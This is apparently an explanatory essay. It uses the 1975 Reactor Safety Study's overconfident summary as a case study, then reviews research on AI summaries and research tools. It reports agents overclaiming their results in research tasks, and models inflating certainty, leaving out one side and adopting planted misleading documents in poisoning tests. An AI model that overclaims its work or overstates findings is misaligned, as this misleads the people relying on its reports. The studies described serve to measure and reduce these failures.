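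The release also said that the agency had received more than 1,800 pages of comments and carefully considered them all. This is a good example of borrowed authority, since the agency could have received just as many pages and ignored the best comments. Lewis and colleagues later found that the study's staff had in some cases evaded cogent criticism or failed to acknowledge it.

The summary's reassurance had practical effects. In January 1979, during *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy, complained that people had used the study to help pass a law limiting companies' liability for nuclear accidents.

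### The Lewis review

In 1977 Udall told the Commission that many people believed the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The Commission instead appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. They included past critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis and colleagues concluded that the error bounds on the accident probabilities were, in general, "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low, because they found mistakes in both directions. The original team had probably underestimated common cause failures. But it had also not accounted for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and it had often chosen cautious values when it was unsure.

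An estimate can be too certain without being too low. With an uncertainty factor of five, an annual core melt probability of 1 in 20,000 could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Lewis's group thought five was too small but did not offer a replacement. If the right factor had been 50, a figure chosen only for illustration, the range would have been 1 in 400 to 1 in a million. By 1978 the industry had about 300 reactor-years of experience without a core melt. Even at an annual probability of 1 in 400, the chance of seeing no melt in that time was about 47%, so experience could not rule out a rate that high.

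Other reviewers thought they could tell which way the estimate was wrong. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the study's average was most likely too pessimistic, by a factor of 12. The company had worked on the original study, so it was hardly neutral. But it also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which makes its agreement with Lewis's group on that point more convincing.

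Much of the missing uncertainty came from applying the results of detailed studies of only two reactors to 98 others. The team did not estimate how much uncertainty this added. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in the calculations, but many other reactors did not have it.

The review also called the study "inscrutable" because readers could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end. Unlike critics of a dam, who could find the discount rate and change it, critics of this study often could not tell which numbers were measurements and which were opinions.

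Lewis's group found the Executive Summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". The group thought it did not emphasize the uncertainties enough or show the full consequences of an accident. Lewis went further and told the Commission that the document was not a summary. He thought its writers had produced a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that the agency should not have presented it as part of the study.

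The group nevertheless called the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it to something as complex as a reactor and be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

### The Commission's decision

On 18 January 1979 the Commission accepted the review's findings. In a statement Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary". The Commission no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable, but it supported wider use of the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment.

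Its instructions to staff were unusually specific:

- Staff had to send the Lewis review and the new statement to everyone known to have received the study. In future they could distribute the study or its Executive Summary only with both documents attached.
- When comparing nuclear risks with other risks, they could not use the study's overall results without indicating the wide range of uncertainty.
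- They could use the study's probabilities to compare one reactor design with another, if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.
- They had to find out which past decisions had relied on the study, so that the Commission could judge whether that reliance was justified.

The rule on comparing designs makes sense because some errors cancel. If an engineer overestimates a valve's failure rate by a factor of ten, they will also overestimate the absolute risk of two designs that depend on it, but they may still rank the designs correctly.

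News reports then simplified the correction. The Washington Post's headline was "'75 Report on Reactor Safety Is Called Unreliable by NRC", although the Commission had called only the overall risk figure unreliable. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, argued that the decision had essentially demolished the claim that reactors were proven safe. An executive from Westinghouse, which built reactors, said the Commission had not really withdrawn its endorsement. Lewis told the same programme that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk.

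The decision also discouraged people from using the method that the Commission had just endorsed. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, quotes Tom Murley, later a senior official there, recalling that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island and the return of the method

Ten weeks after the decision, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained out of a reactor. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed, and the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted, but very little radioactivity reached the public.

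Before the study, safety engineers had worried mainly about large pipe breaks. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than people had thought. In 1978, Lewis's group complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Rasmussen's team had identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, though not the exact sequence, and the reactor there had a different design from those the team had analysed. The Executive Summary explained how a loss of cooling water could melt a core, but it did not single out small leaks or operator error, so its readers missed what was probably the study's most useful result.

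After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment. According to Bartel, a 1990 study of five plants, with more than 15 years of new data, got results similar to the 1975 study's and found the plants somewhat safer. In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and techniques allowed. Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's review, said 40 years after the 1975 study that its accident frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident sequence. His assessment seems too generous about external hazards. The study had concluded that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk, which Lewis's group doubted, and in 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to core melts in three reactors at Fukushima.

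Even if later data show that the 1975 estimates were about right, Rasmussen's team did not have enough evidence at the time to justify the confidence of the Executive Summary. The error bounds in the body of the study were also too narrow. The case supports judging a method separately from a summary of its results. Fault trees were a good way to find weak points in a reactor, but that did not make the figure of one in five billion reliable. A reader who dismissed fault trees because of the Executive Summary would also have dismissed the warning about small leaks.

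People wrote the Executive Summary and the press release for an industry and a regulator that badly wanted good news. Language models are not the only source of overconfident summaries, so a fair test of an AI summary would compare it with what people write from the same sources. An AI summary may be harder to correct, though, because it can change each time someone asks and may have only one reader. Lewis's group had a fixed document to examine for a year, and the Commission knew where to send the corrections.

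## Do AI summaries make findings sound more certain than their sources?

In most published tests they do, but the size of the effect varies widely between models, and a few models tend to be too cautious on some tasks.

A summary can overstate a finding by applying it to a wider population or setting than the study covered (overgeneralization) or by stating it more confidently than the source did (certainty inflation). Either error can occur without the other. For example, if a study of 40 teenagers found that a drug probably helped them, the summary "The drug may help children" is cautious but too broad, while "The drug helped these 40 teenagers" is suitably narrow but too confident.

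### Conclusions that outgrow the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the texts they came from: 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full-length medical articles. They checked the conclusions of each source and each summary for three features:

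- Generics, which are statements about a whole category with no "some", "many" or percentage, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- The present tense. "The treatment worked" describes the patients in a trial, while "the treatment works" seems to cover everyone else too.
- Recommendations, such as advice that doctors should use a treatment.

A summary counted as an overgeneralization if its conclusions had one of these features and the source's did not. Summaries were judged only against their sources, so changing "worked" to "works" counted as an error even if the treatment does work for everybody.

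In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, and left out the dose and the trial's 26-week length.

Peters and Chin-Yee asked AI models to summarize 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a generalized conclusion. When the prompt simply requested a summary, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Across all the prompts they tried, the rate of generalized conclusions in these three models' summaries was 26 to 73 percentage points higher than in the originals.

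The Claude models did best, with scores of 19 for Claude 2, 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of them differed significantly from the originals over the whole experiment. This makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet look better than it was, because ChatGPT-4.5 scored 41 and did differ significantly.

Most of the models did worse when asked to be accurate. A prompt with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. The number of DeepSeek summaries with such conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with a drop from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this.

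### Measuring lost hedges

Many of the overgeneralized summaries still contained a "may" or a "suggests", so a separate test has to establish whether hedges survive. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that express a different degree of certainty from their source. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the shift for each pair is

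δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ is inflation and a negative one is deflation.

The team could not measure c directly, so they estimated the shift by comparing the two texts. They asked a language model, gpt-5.4-mini, which text stated the main finding with greater certainty, without revealing which was the original. The model chose from five answers, ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B". The team then swapped the order of the texts and asked again. If the two answers agreed on the direction but not the strength, the team kept the weaker one. If the answers favored different texts, the team counted a tie.

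As a check on this judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, while a typical individual's answers correlated with the average of the others at 0.34. This makes the judge a reasonable stand-in for a group of readers. But the weak agreement means that many of the shifts it found would not be apparent to every reader. The headline rate also counts a slight shift the same as a large one.

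The main experiments used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Models paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a new audience, in the style of the New York Times for the science and in plain language for the radiology. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty. The last two columns give each model's ratio of increases in certainty to decreases.

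| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language | Raised per lowered, science | Raised per lowered, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
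| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama did not, and gpt-5.4-nano did so only in radiology. Hedged sentences have more room to become certain than confident ones, but this does not explain the whole imbalance. Every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain science sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

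These tests used single sentences and mostly small, cheap models, though Belem and colleagues also tried larger models on two of the tasks. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, which still raised certainty more often than it lowered it. GPT-5.4's rate was 46.1%, no better overall than that of the smallest model in its family, but it lowered certainty in about 31% of the news rewrites and raised it in only 15.1%. In radiology paraphrases, it raised certainty in 16.2% and lowered it in about 3%.

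In the test closest to real AI summarization, the five original models summarized 500 academic abstracts as if for a literature review. They changed the certainty of only 15–25% of the claims, but the changes were much more one-sided, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. The team did not check these document-level judgements against those of human readers, so the figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

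Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. The team had each model paraphrase its own output five times. In radiology, the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In science, nearly all of the change came in the first round. The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedging expressions per 100 words, so there was more hedging to lose. Statements by alignment researchers about future systems are often heavily hedged too, and a tool that summarizes a blog post about a summary of a poll is producing the third rewrite of the poll's findings.

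When the team told the models to keep the meaning intact, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Of the three instructions, only the one about certainty removed the bias towards overstatement. About 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty, but they understated findings as often as they overstated them.

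The two studies found opposite effects from lowering temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, but it increased distortion in the tests by Belem and colleagues, mostly by raising certainty. Both results may be right because the studies measured different errors, but users can't count on a low temperature to prevent overstatement.

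### An example from alignment training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard alignment method in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Peters and Chin-Yee discuss it as a possible cause of overgeneralization. They write that studies have found it made models more helpful but "often led them to express unwarranted confidence". They add that models "may learn to prioritize confident fluency over caution and precision".

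An inflated summary, invented here, might read: "Training on human feedback teaches language models to put confidence before caution."

| Source | Inflated version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "often" | left out | Scope: a frequent result becomes a universal one |
| "led" | "teaches" | Tense: what happened in past studies becomes a standing fact |
| "studies have found" | left out | Certainty: a reported finding becomes plain truth |
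| "may learn" | "teaches" | Certainty: a conjecture becomes an established mechanism |

The citation would be real, and a reader who checked it quickly would find every idea in the summary somewhere on the cited page. The changes don't save space, because "In some studies, training on human feedback often made models overconfident" is accurate and one word shorter.

It is still unclear whether training on human preferences causes models to overstate certainty. Belem and colleagues also suspect it does, but they point out that existing studies of this training did not look at rewriting. Models may also pick up the habit from science journalism, which tends to drop hedges. The team tested whether models are more likely to inflate claims they endorse when asked, and found no meaningful correlation.

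### Are people any better?

People inflate findings too, as they did in the Executive Summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that media coverage inflates around 30% of scientific findings. They also ran their judge on journalists' news stories about the findings in their science dataset. The certainty differed from the source in 23.9% of these stories, compared with 44.3–75.3% of the small models' news rewrites. This is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists were writing whole articles with their own aims and extra information.

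Peters and Chin-Yee's human comparison is better controlled because people and models summarized the same 100 medical articles. The human summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest that medical experts write for other experts, and were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones.

Reading the odds ratio of 4.85 as "five times as often" overstates how much more the AI summaries overgeneralized than the human ones. If 30% of the human summaries had overgeneralized (a figure chosen only for illustration), their odds would be 3 to 7. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 14.6 to 7 for the AI summaries, or 68%, which is a little more than twice the human rate. The comparison also included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Including the Claude models would probably have made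 the gap smaller.

How accurately people summarize research depends heavily on who is writing and what source they start from. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) cites a study of news stories about health research that had found only correlations. When the university's press release claimed cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with only 18% when the release was careful. An expert digest is therefore a demanding standard for an AI summary. It is the right standard for a researcher who would otherwise have read a specialist's review, but someone who would have relied on press coverage may lose little by switching to AI summaries.

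### The systems of late 2026

The most recent broad test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), covers seven deep research tools. It uses "smoothing" for a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

Their method has a language model extract the main conclusions from a report. One AI agent then searches all the cited documents for support, and another searches them for anything that qualifies or contradicts the conclusion. After sorting this evidence by topic, a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading.

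On four sets of research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 25–27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 23–32% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46–60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because one of two human annotators scored a sample of 73 conclusions and agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Scores of 4 or 5 were rare except for Gemini and the two open-source systems.

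The systems smoothed findings more when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising. That wording presupposes that one is better, and the systems dropped qualifications to justify choosing one. Many questions about alignment have this form, such as whether interpretability is more promising than a rival technique.

It is hard to say whether the bias has shrunk, because the studies measured different things (smoothing, overgeneralization and certainty distortion) and Singha Roy and colleagues did not score any reports written by people. None of the studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, but overstatement was still common in systems released well after the ones Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Claude was the safest choice in their 2025 study but overstated about twice as often as the GPT models in this one, so the 2025 results would have been a poor guide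 to choosing a tool for this purpose.

Narrower tasks give better results. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had models answer set questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven. Extracting what one paper reports seems much safer than drawing a conclusion from twenty. AI agents also have trouble describing their own work accurately. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) set agents 100 research tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 77 of them and Claude Opus 4.8 in 86.

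### What the tools read

AI summaries lose caveats partly because the models often don't read the sources they cite. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results. Luna's were snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which are unlikely to include a caveat from deep in a paper.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match each claim to its evidence. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either step alone reduced the share much less. The new reports often kept the same main conclusions but added the necessary limits. For example, one report had originally recommended only "soft and probabilistic" protection for what a model has already learned.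 The new version also listed hard freezing as an option, because the sources contained evidence that it worked.

A tool that reads abstracts carefully may still make findings sound too certain if the abstracts do. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section stated it most weakly, and abstracts generally stated it more strongly. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. This evidence is indirect and comes from one model and one publisher. The model had the whole article when it rated the abstract, and it did not write any summaries.

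Machine-learning abstracts, where much alignment research appears, have also become less hedged. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, counted words in papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. For abstracts of average length, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level.

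Jang and colleagues think this pattern fits AI writing tools removing hedges, since a general change in how scientists write should also have increased assertive words. That argument is weak, because authors could easily drop hedges without adding assertive words. Thelwall cites an earlier count in the journal Science that found hedges declining between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Whatever the cause, a summary can now sound exactly as certain as the abstract and still overstate what the authors know.

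Models also seem to take unqualified statements at face value. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people and two models 18 research conclusions in different wordings. The models interpreted the conclusions most broadly, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" about one point more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them about 0.7 points more credible. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them less credible than laypeople did.

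People and chatbots in the study also chose the best way to report a significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. Most people preferred "this study suggests", as did DeepSeek. ChatGPT-5's choice matches the most common change in the 2025 tests, from a quantified statement to a generic one, though choosing a wording in a survey differs from writing a summary.

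*Stance Drift* (2026) suggests that models sometimes mistake cautious support for opposition when they pass on people's positions. An alignment researcher who backs a technique but lists its weaknesses could then appear in a summary as a critic of it.

### Can a second model catch the change?

A developer might have another model check the summary against its source. Kaliutau tested this kind of check by making one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some" to "all", and having four models judge whether the meaning was the same. In one condition the rest of the passage stayed as it was, and in another a model had reworded it.

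Rewording the passages made the planted changes harder for the checkers to catch. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the planted words differed, and 60 of 77 after the rewording. For GLM 5.3 Flash, the most careful of the four, the number rose from none to 18 of 78. In one case DeepSeek flagged the change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage. Other changes introduced during rewording may account for some of the increase. Kaliutau found possible ones in 20 of the 24 passages he reviewed, though those changes gave the checkers more reason to reject the passages.

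*Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well models turn research into policy briefs, similarly reports that leading models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported because the models missed limits on scope.

This could cast doubt on the other experiments, which also used models as judges. But Belem and colleagues asked their judge specifically about certainty, while Kaliutau gave his checkers only a general instruction about meaning. When he added a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency, scope and causes, three of the four checkers approved at most one altered passage each. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, still approved 19 of 80.

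## Which papers and which side of a dispute does an AI summary present?

An AI summary mostly presents the side that its selected papers favour, so the way papers are selected can change which side it presents. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, found this while reviewing research on how food systems become more sustainable. They collected 280 papers with help from several chatbots. Two of the researchers rated every paper for relevance and agreed on the best 31. A second set contained the 31 papers that Anthropic's model Claude rated highest. The team gave Claude the same prompt with each set and got two very different reviews.

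Claude wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review from the papers it had selected itself and a critical review from the papers the researchers had selected, though nobody had asked for either slant. The neutral review centred on a leading theory in which innovations grow in local niches and then change the wider system. The critical review stressed colonial history and unequal power, and listed objections to the leading theory without explaining the theory itself. In the neutral review, Claude called for future research on power and the Global South, although many papers in the researchers' selection had already explored both.

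Only six papers, about 20%, were in both sets. Two random sets of 31 would share three or four on average (31 × 31 ÷ 280 ≈ 3.4), so Claude and the researchers clearly valued different things. But the two researchers also disagreed. Before they discussed their ratings, their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 between one of them and Claude. Another pair of experts would probably have picked a different 31 papers and ended up with a third kind of review. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the choice of papers affects the review than that AI chooses papers badly.

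The study by Lahlou and colleagues is also qualitative and covers only one topic. The people who judged the reviews had chosen the papers for one of them and knew which one it was. Lahlou and colleagues attribute Claude's tendency to favor mainstream work to its training, but did not test this.

Claude left out 11 of the 31 papers the researchers had chosen, and one researcher spent eight hours finding and filling the gaps. The conversation also made later drafts more one-sided. After the researchers had edited the critical review and asked Claude to improve it, Claude produced a much more radical text suggesting that real change might require land occupations and food riots. Lahlou had to ask for a milder version. A user's leanings can therefore determine which side a summary favors, even if the user wanted a neutral one.

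### How papers get into a summary

A tool that disproportionately cites famous papers will tend to present established views. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined the real references that language models supplied in four fields. The median reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in those fields had 50 to 100. This comparison overstates the bias because human authors also disproportionately cite famous papers, so their reference lists would be a fairer baseline.

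*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite effect among people who used AI to search. After Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, its users found less-cited works than before. Researchers who wrote with language models also cited more books and more recent, less-cited papers. Both findings can be right. A model that generates references from memory will mostly produce famous ones, while a search tool can find anything in its index and a person makes the final choice.

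The order in which a tool finds papers also affects which evidence it reads. An early paper that supports a claim can lead the tool to search for similar papers and stop before it finds any counterevidence. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, tested this on 200 questions from medical reviews, covering 3,169 studies. Each study had a score from −1 to +1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. Two language models searched the same studies on each question for four rounds, with either the supporting or the opposing studies listed first. The average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

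Xiao and colleagues measured which studies the models read but didn't examine the summaries they would have written. They also developed a correction that averages the predicted scores for all available studies, then adjusts that average using the studies the model read. A study counts for more if the model was unlikely to pick it. For example, if the model had a 1 in 20 chance of picking a particular study out of ten, half the chance under random choice, that study's prediction error counts double. In the medical test, the correction made the result 39% less dependent on order and 9% more accurate. It requires a full list of the available studies and the probability of each choice, which a developer could record but users of commercial tools generally can't see.

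A second tool may select different sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the same query could produce different sources, summaries and wording. Most of those queries asked for information, so the comparison provides little evidence about disputes.

### How often do the tools leave out one side?

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often public AI search and research tools gave one-sided answers in August 2025. The study used 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. A language model, GPT-5, split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as for, against or neutral towards the view implied in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for that view and one against.

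GPT-5 also rated how confident each answer sounded, from 1 to 5. An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and scored 5. On 100 answers, these ratings correlated at 0.72 with human annotators' ratings. To measure citation support, GPT-5 compared every statement with the full text of every source the tool listed. These judgements correlated at 0.62 with human ones, so the support figures are less reliable than the confidence ratings.

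| Deep research tool | One-sided answers (%) | Overconfident answers (%) | Relevant statements that no listed source supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| YouChat | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 |
| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 |

The questions favoured one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5 Deep Research argued for a ban on bottled water when the team asked why it should be banned, and against a ban when they asked why it should not be. A helpful librarian might also answer the question as asked. The figures therefore show how often tools leave out the other side when the user has hinted at a preference. Neutral questions would probably produce fewer one-sided answers.

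The definition is also lenient because a single sentence for the other side makes an answer count as balanced. This favours long answers, and GPT-5 Deep Research wrote about 142 statements per answer, compared with 24 to 53 for the others.

Few of the one-sided answers sounded strongly confident. Copilot left out one side of nearly every debate but never did so in the most confident tone. So hedged prose doesn't show that a summary has covered both sides. A researcher who asks "Why will interpretability fail to detect deception?" could get a cautious, well-cited answer and never learn that many experts disagree with the question's premise.

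More recently, *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when the documents favour one side. The researchers gave models from four companies documents on 210 controversial questions. They scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, then averaged the scores. Next they added documents that argued for only one side. When these made up an average of 18.9% of the ProCon documents on a topic, all four models' answers shifted towards that side, and larger shares caused larger shifts. The added documents were accurate, so fact-checking them would not have prevented this. Models may also have leanings of their own, perhaps including one in favour of AI, which could add to the effect or offset it.

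Yang and colleagues reduced the shift by giving the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and telling it to avoid bias. This brought the average score closer to zero by an estimated 0.106 to 0.350. But if nine in ten researchers reject a claim, two documents on each side make the minority look as large as the majority. The average score would not reveal this problem. It would also be zero if half the answers argued only for their propositions and half only against.

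A benchmark called *Super Research* (2026) has a better definition of balance. It measures whether a report's certainty and distribution of evidence match the ambiguity in a reference map of the subject. But someone has to draw that map, and experts from opposed camps on AI risk would probably draw different ones.

### What one misleading document can do

Two tests from July 2026 examined how deep research tools handle documents that are wrong. Both used private collections, so no false material reached the public web.

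*Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested six combinations of tool and model on 100 report-writing tasks. When the document collection contained nothing misleading, no report adopted the false conclusion that the researchers had chosen for the task. With one misleading document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding up to four more made little difference, but timing mattered much more. The false conclusion was adopted in 40.5% of reports when the tool encountered the document at the start of its research, and in 85.5% when it encountered the document just before writing. Tools that encountered it early could apparently still find better information in later searches.

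The falsehoods were detectable, since the researchers kept only documents that five language models with web search had each identified as misleading when asked to check them. Telling a tool to verify its evidence helped, as did having a second agent check the finished report, but neither removed the problem. Gemini Deep Research, the one commercial product in the test, did somewhat better with a single document, adopting the false conclusion in 27% of reports. With three documents, the rate was 54% if they seemed to come from prestigious institutions and 8% if they seemed to come from obscure ones.

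*DRNoise* (2026) helps explain these failures. Each of its 100 questions has one correct answer, which an agent can work out only by combining several records. For example, it might have to compare safety certificates with delivery logs to find the one supplier that met two conditions. Adding a short document that directly stated a wrong answer reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. Two other models that had done well without the document got almost every question wrong with it.

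GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record every time, but it stopped looking sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the relevant records at once, along with the false document, it got 91 of the 100 questions right. The model could mostly reason its way past the false document, but when it had to search for the records itself, it usually settled for an easy answer. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 in one set of runs. Guidance to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to 67, though that guidance was written with this kind of false document in mind.

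Favoring direct statements over the underlying evidence is an especially relevant problem when an AI tool summarizes expert opinion. An article may state that "most alignment researchers expect interpretability to scale," while the evidence may be in a survey's table of responses and a dozen forum comments. The tool will tend to repeat the article. If the article is wrong, a researcher using the tool may get a mistaken account of the survey, even though the survey is easy to find.

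The rates apply only when a suitable misleading document is already in the collection, and neither test measured how often tools encounter one in ordinary use. Both tests also used claims that the researchers could show to be false, whereas on a contested claim, each camp may consider the other's documents misleading.

### Are invented references still a problem?

Invented references seem to be a smaller problem in AI-written text than one-sided selection, although they are its best-known fault. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against databases of publications. Some real references match no database entry because the title contains an error or the source is obscure, so the team measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models came into wide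 use.

By August 2025 the excess was 1.91% of references in SSRN, an archive of social science preprints, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers. It was 0.39% in the main preprint archive for physics, mathematics and computer science. Assuming these trends continued to the end of the year, the team estimated that the four archives they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few, scattered among real references.

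These figures describe papers that people submitted, often after some checking. In earlier experiments that asked models for references, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references did not exist. Tools that take references from a database do much better. *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, describes a September 2025 test in which a writer there tried to trick Consensus, a search engine for research papers, into inventing papers. He found no fake references, though he did not check them all.

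Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references had survived. Later authors, and AI tools that read those papers, may copy them. Invented references also tend to credit prominent scientists. Where the named authors were real people, they had 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tended to credit prominent scientists, which suggests that AI use may distort reading lists even when every reference exists.

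### Why counting papers for and against goes wrong

Some tools tally a set of papers, as the Consensus Meter does with its coloured bar. According to McGill OSS, the quality of each study does not seem to affect the result. For the question "Can ivermectin treat cancer?", which the average user is probably asking about humans, the bar leaned towards yes, while the text beside it said that there was not enough evidence in humans.

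Vote counting means judging a question by how many papers support each answer. Statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in 1980 that it can fail even when every study is honestly reported and correctly labeled. Suppose a treatment works, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. On average, six out of 20 such studies will detect it. The chance that a majority will detect it is about 2%.

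More studies make this worse, because the share of positive results tends to get closer to 30% as studies are added. The chance that the majority is correct is about 5% with 10 studies, 2% with 20 and 0.1% with 50.

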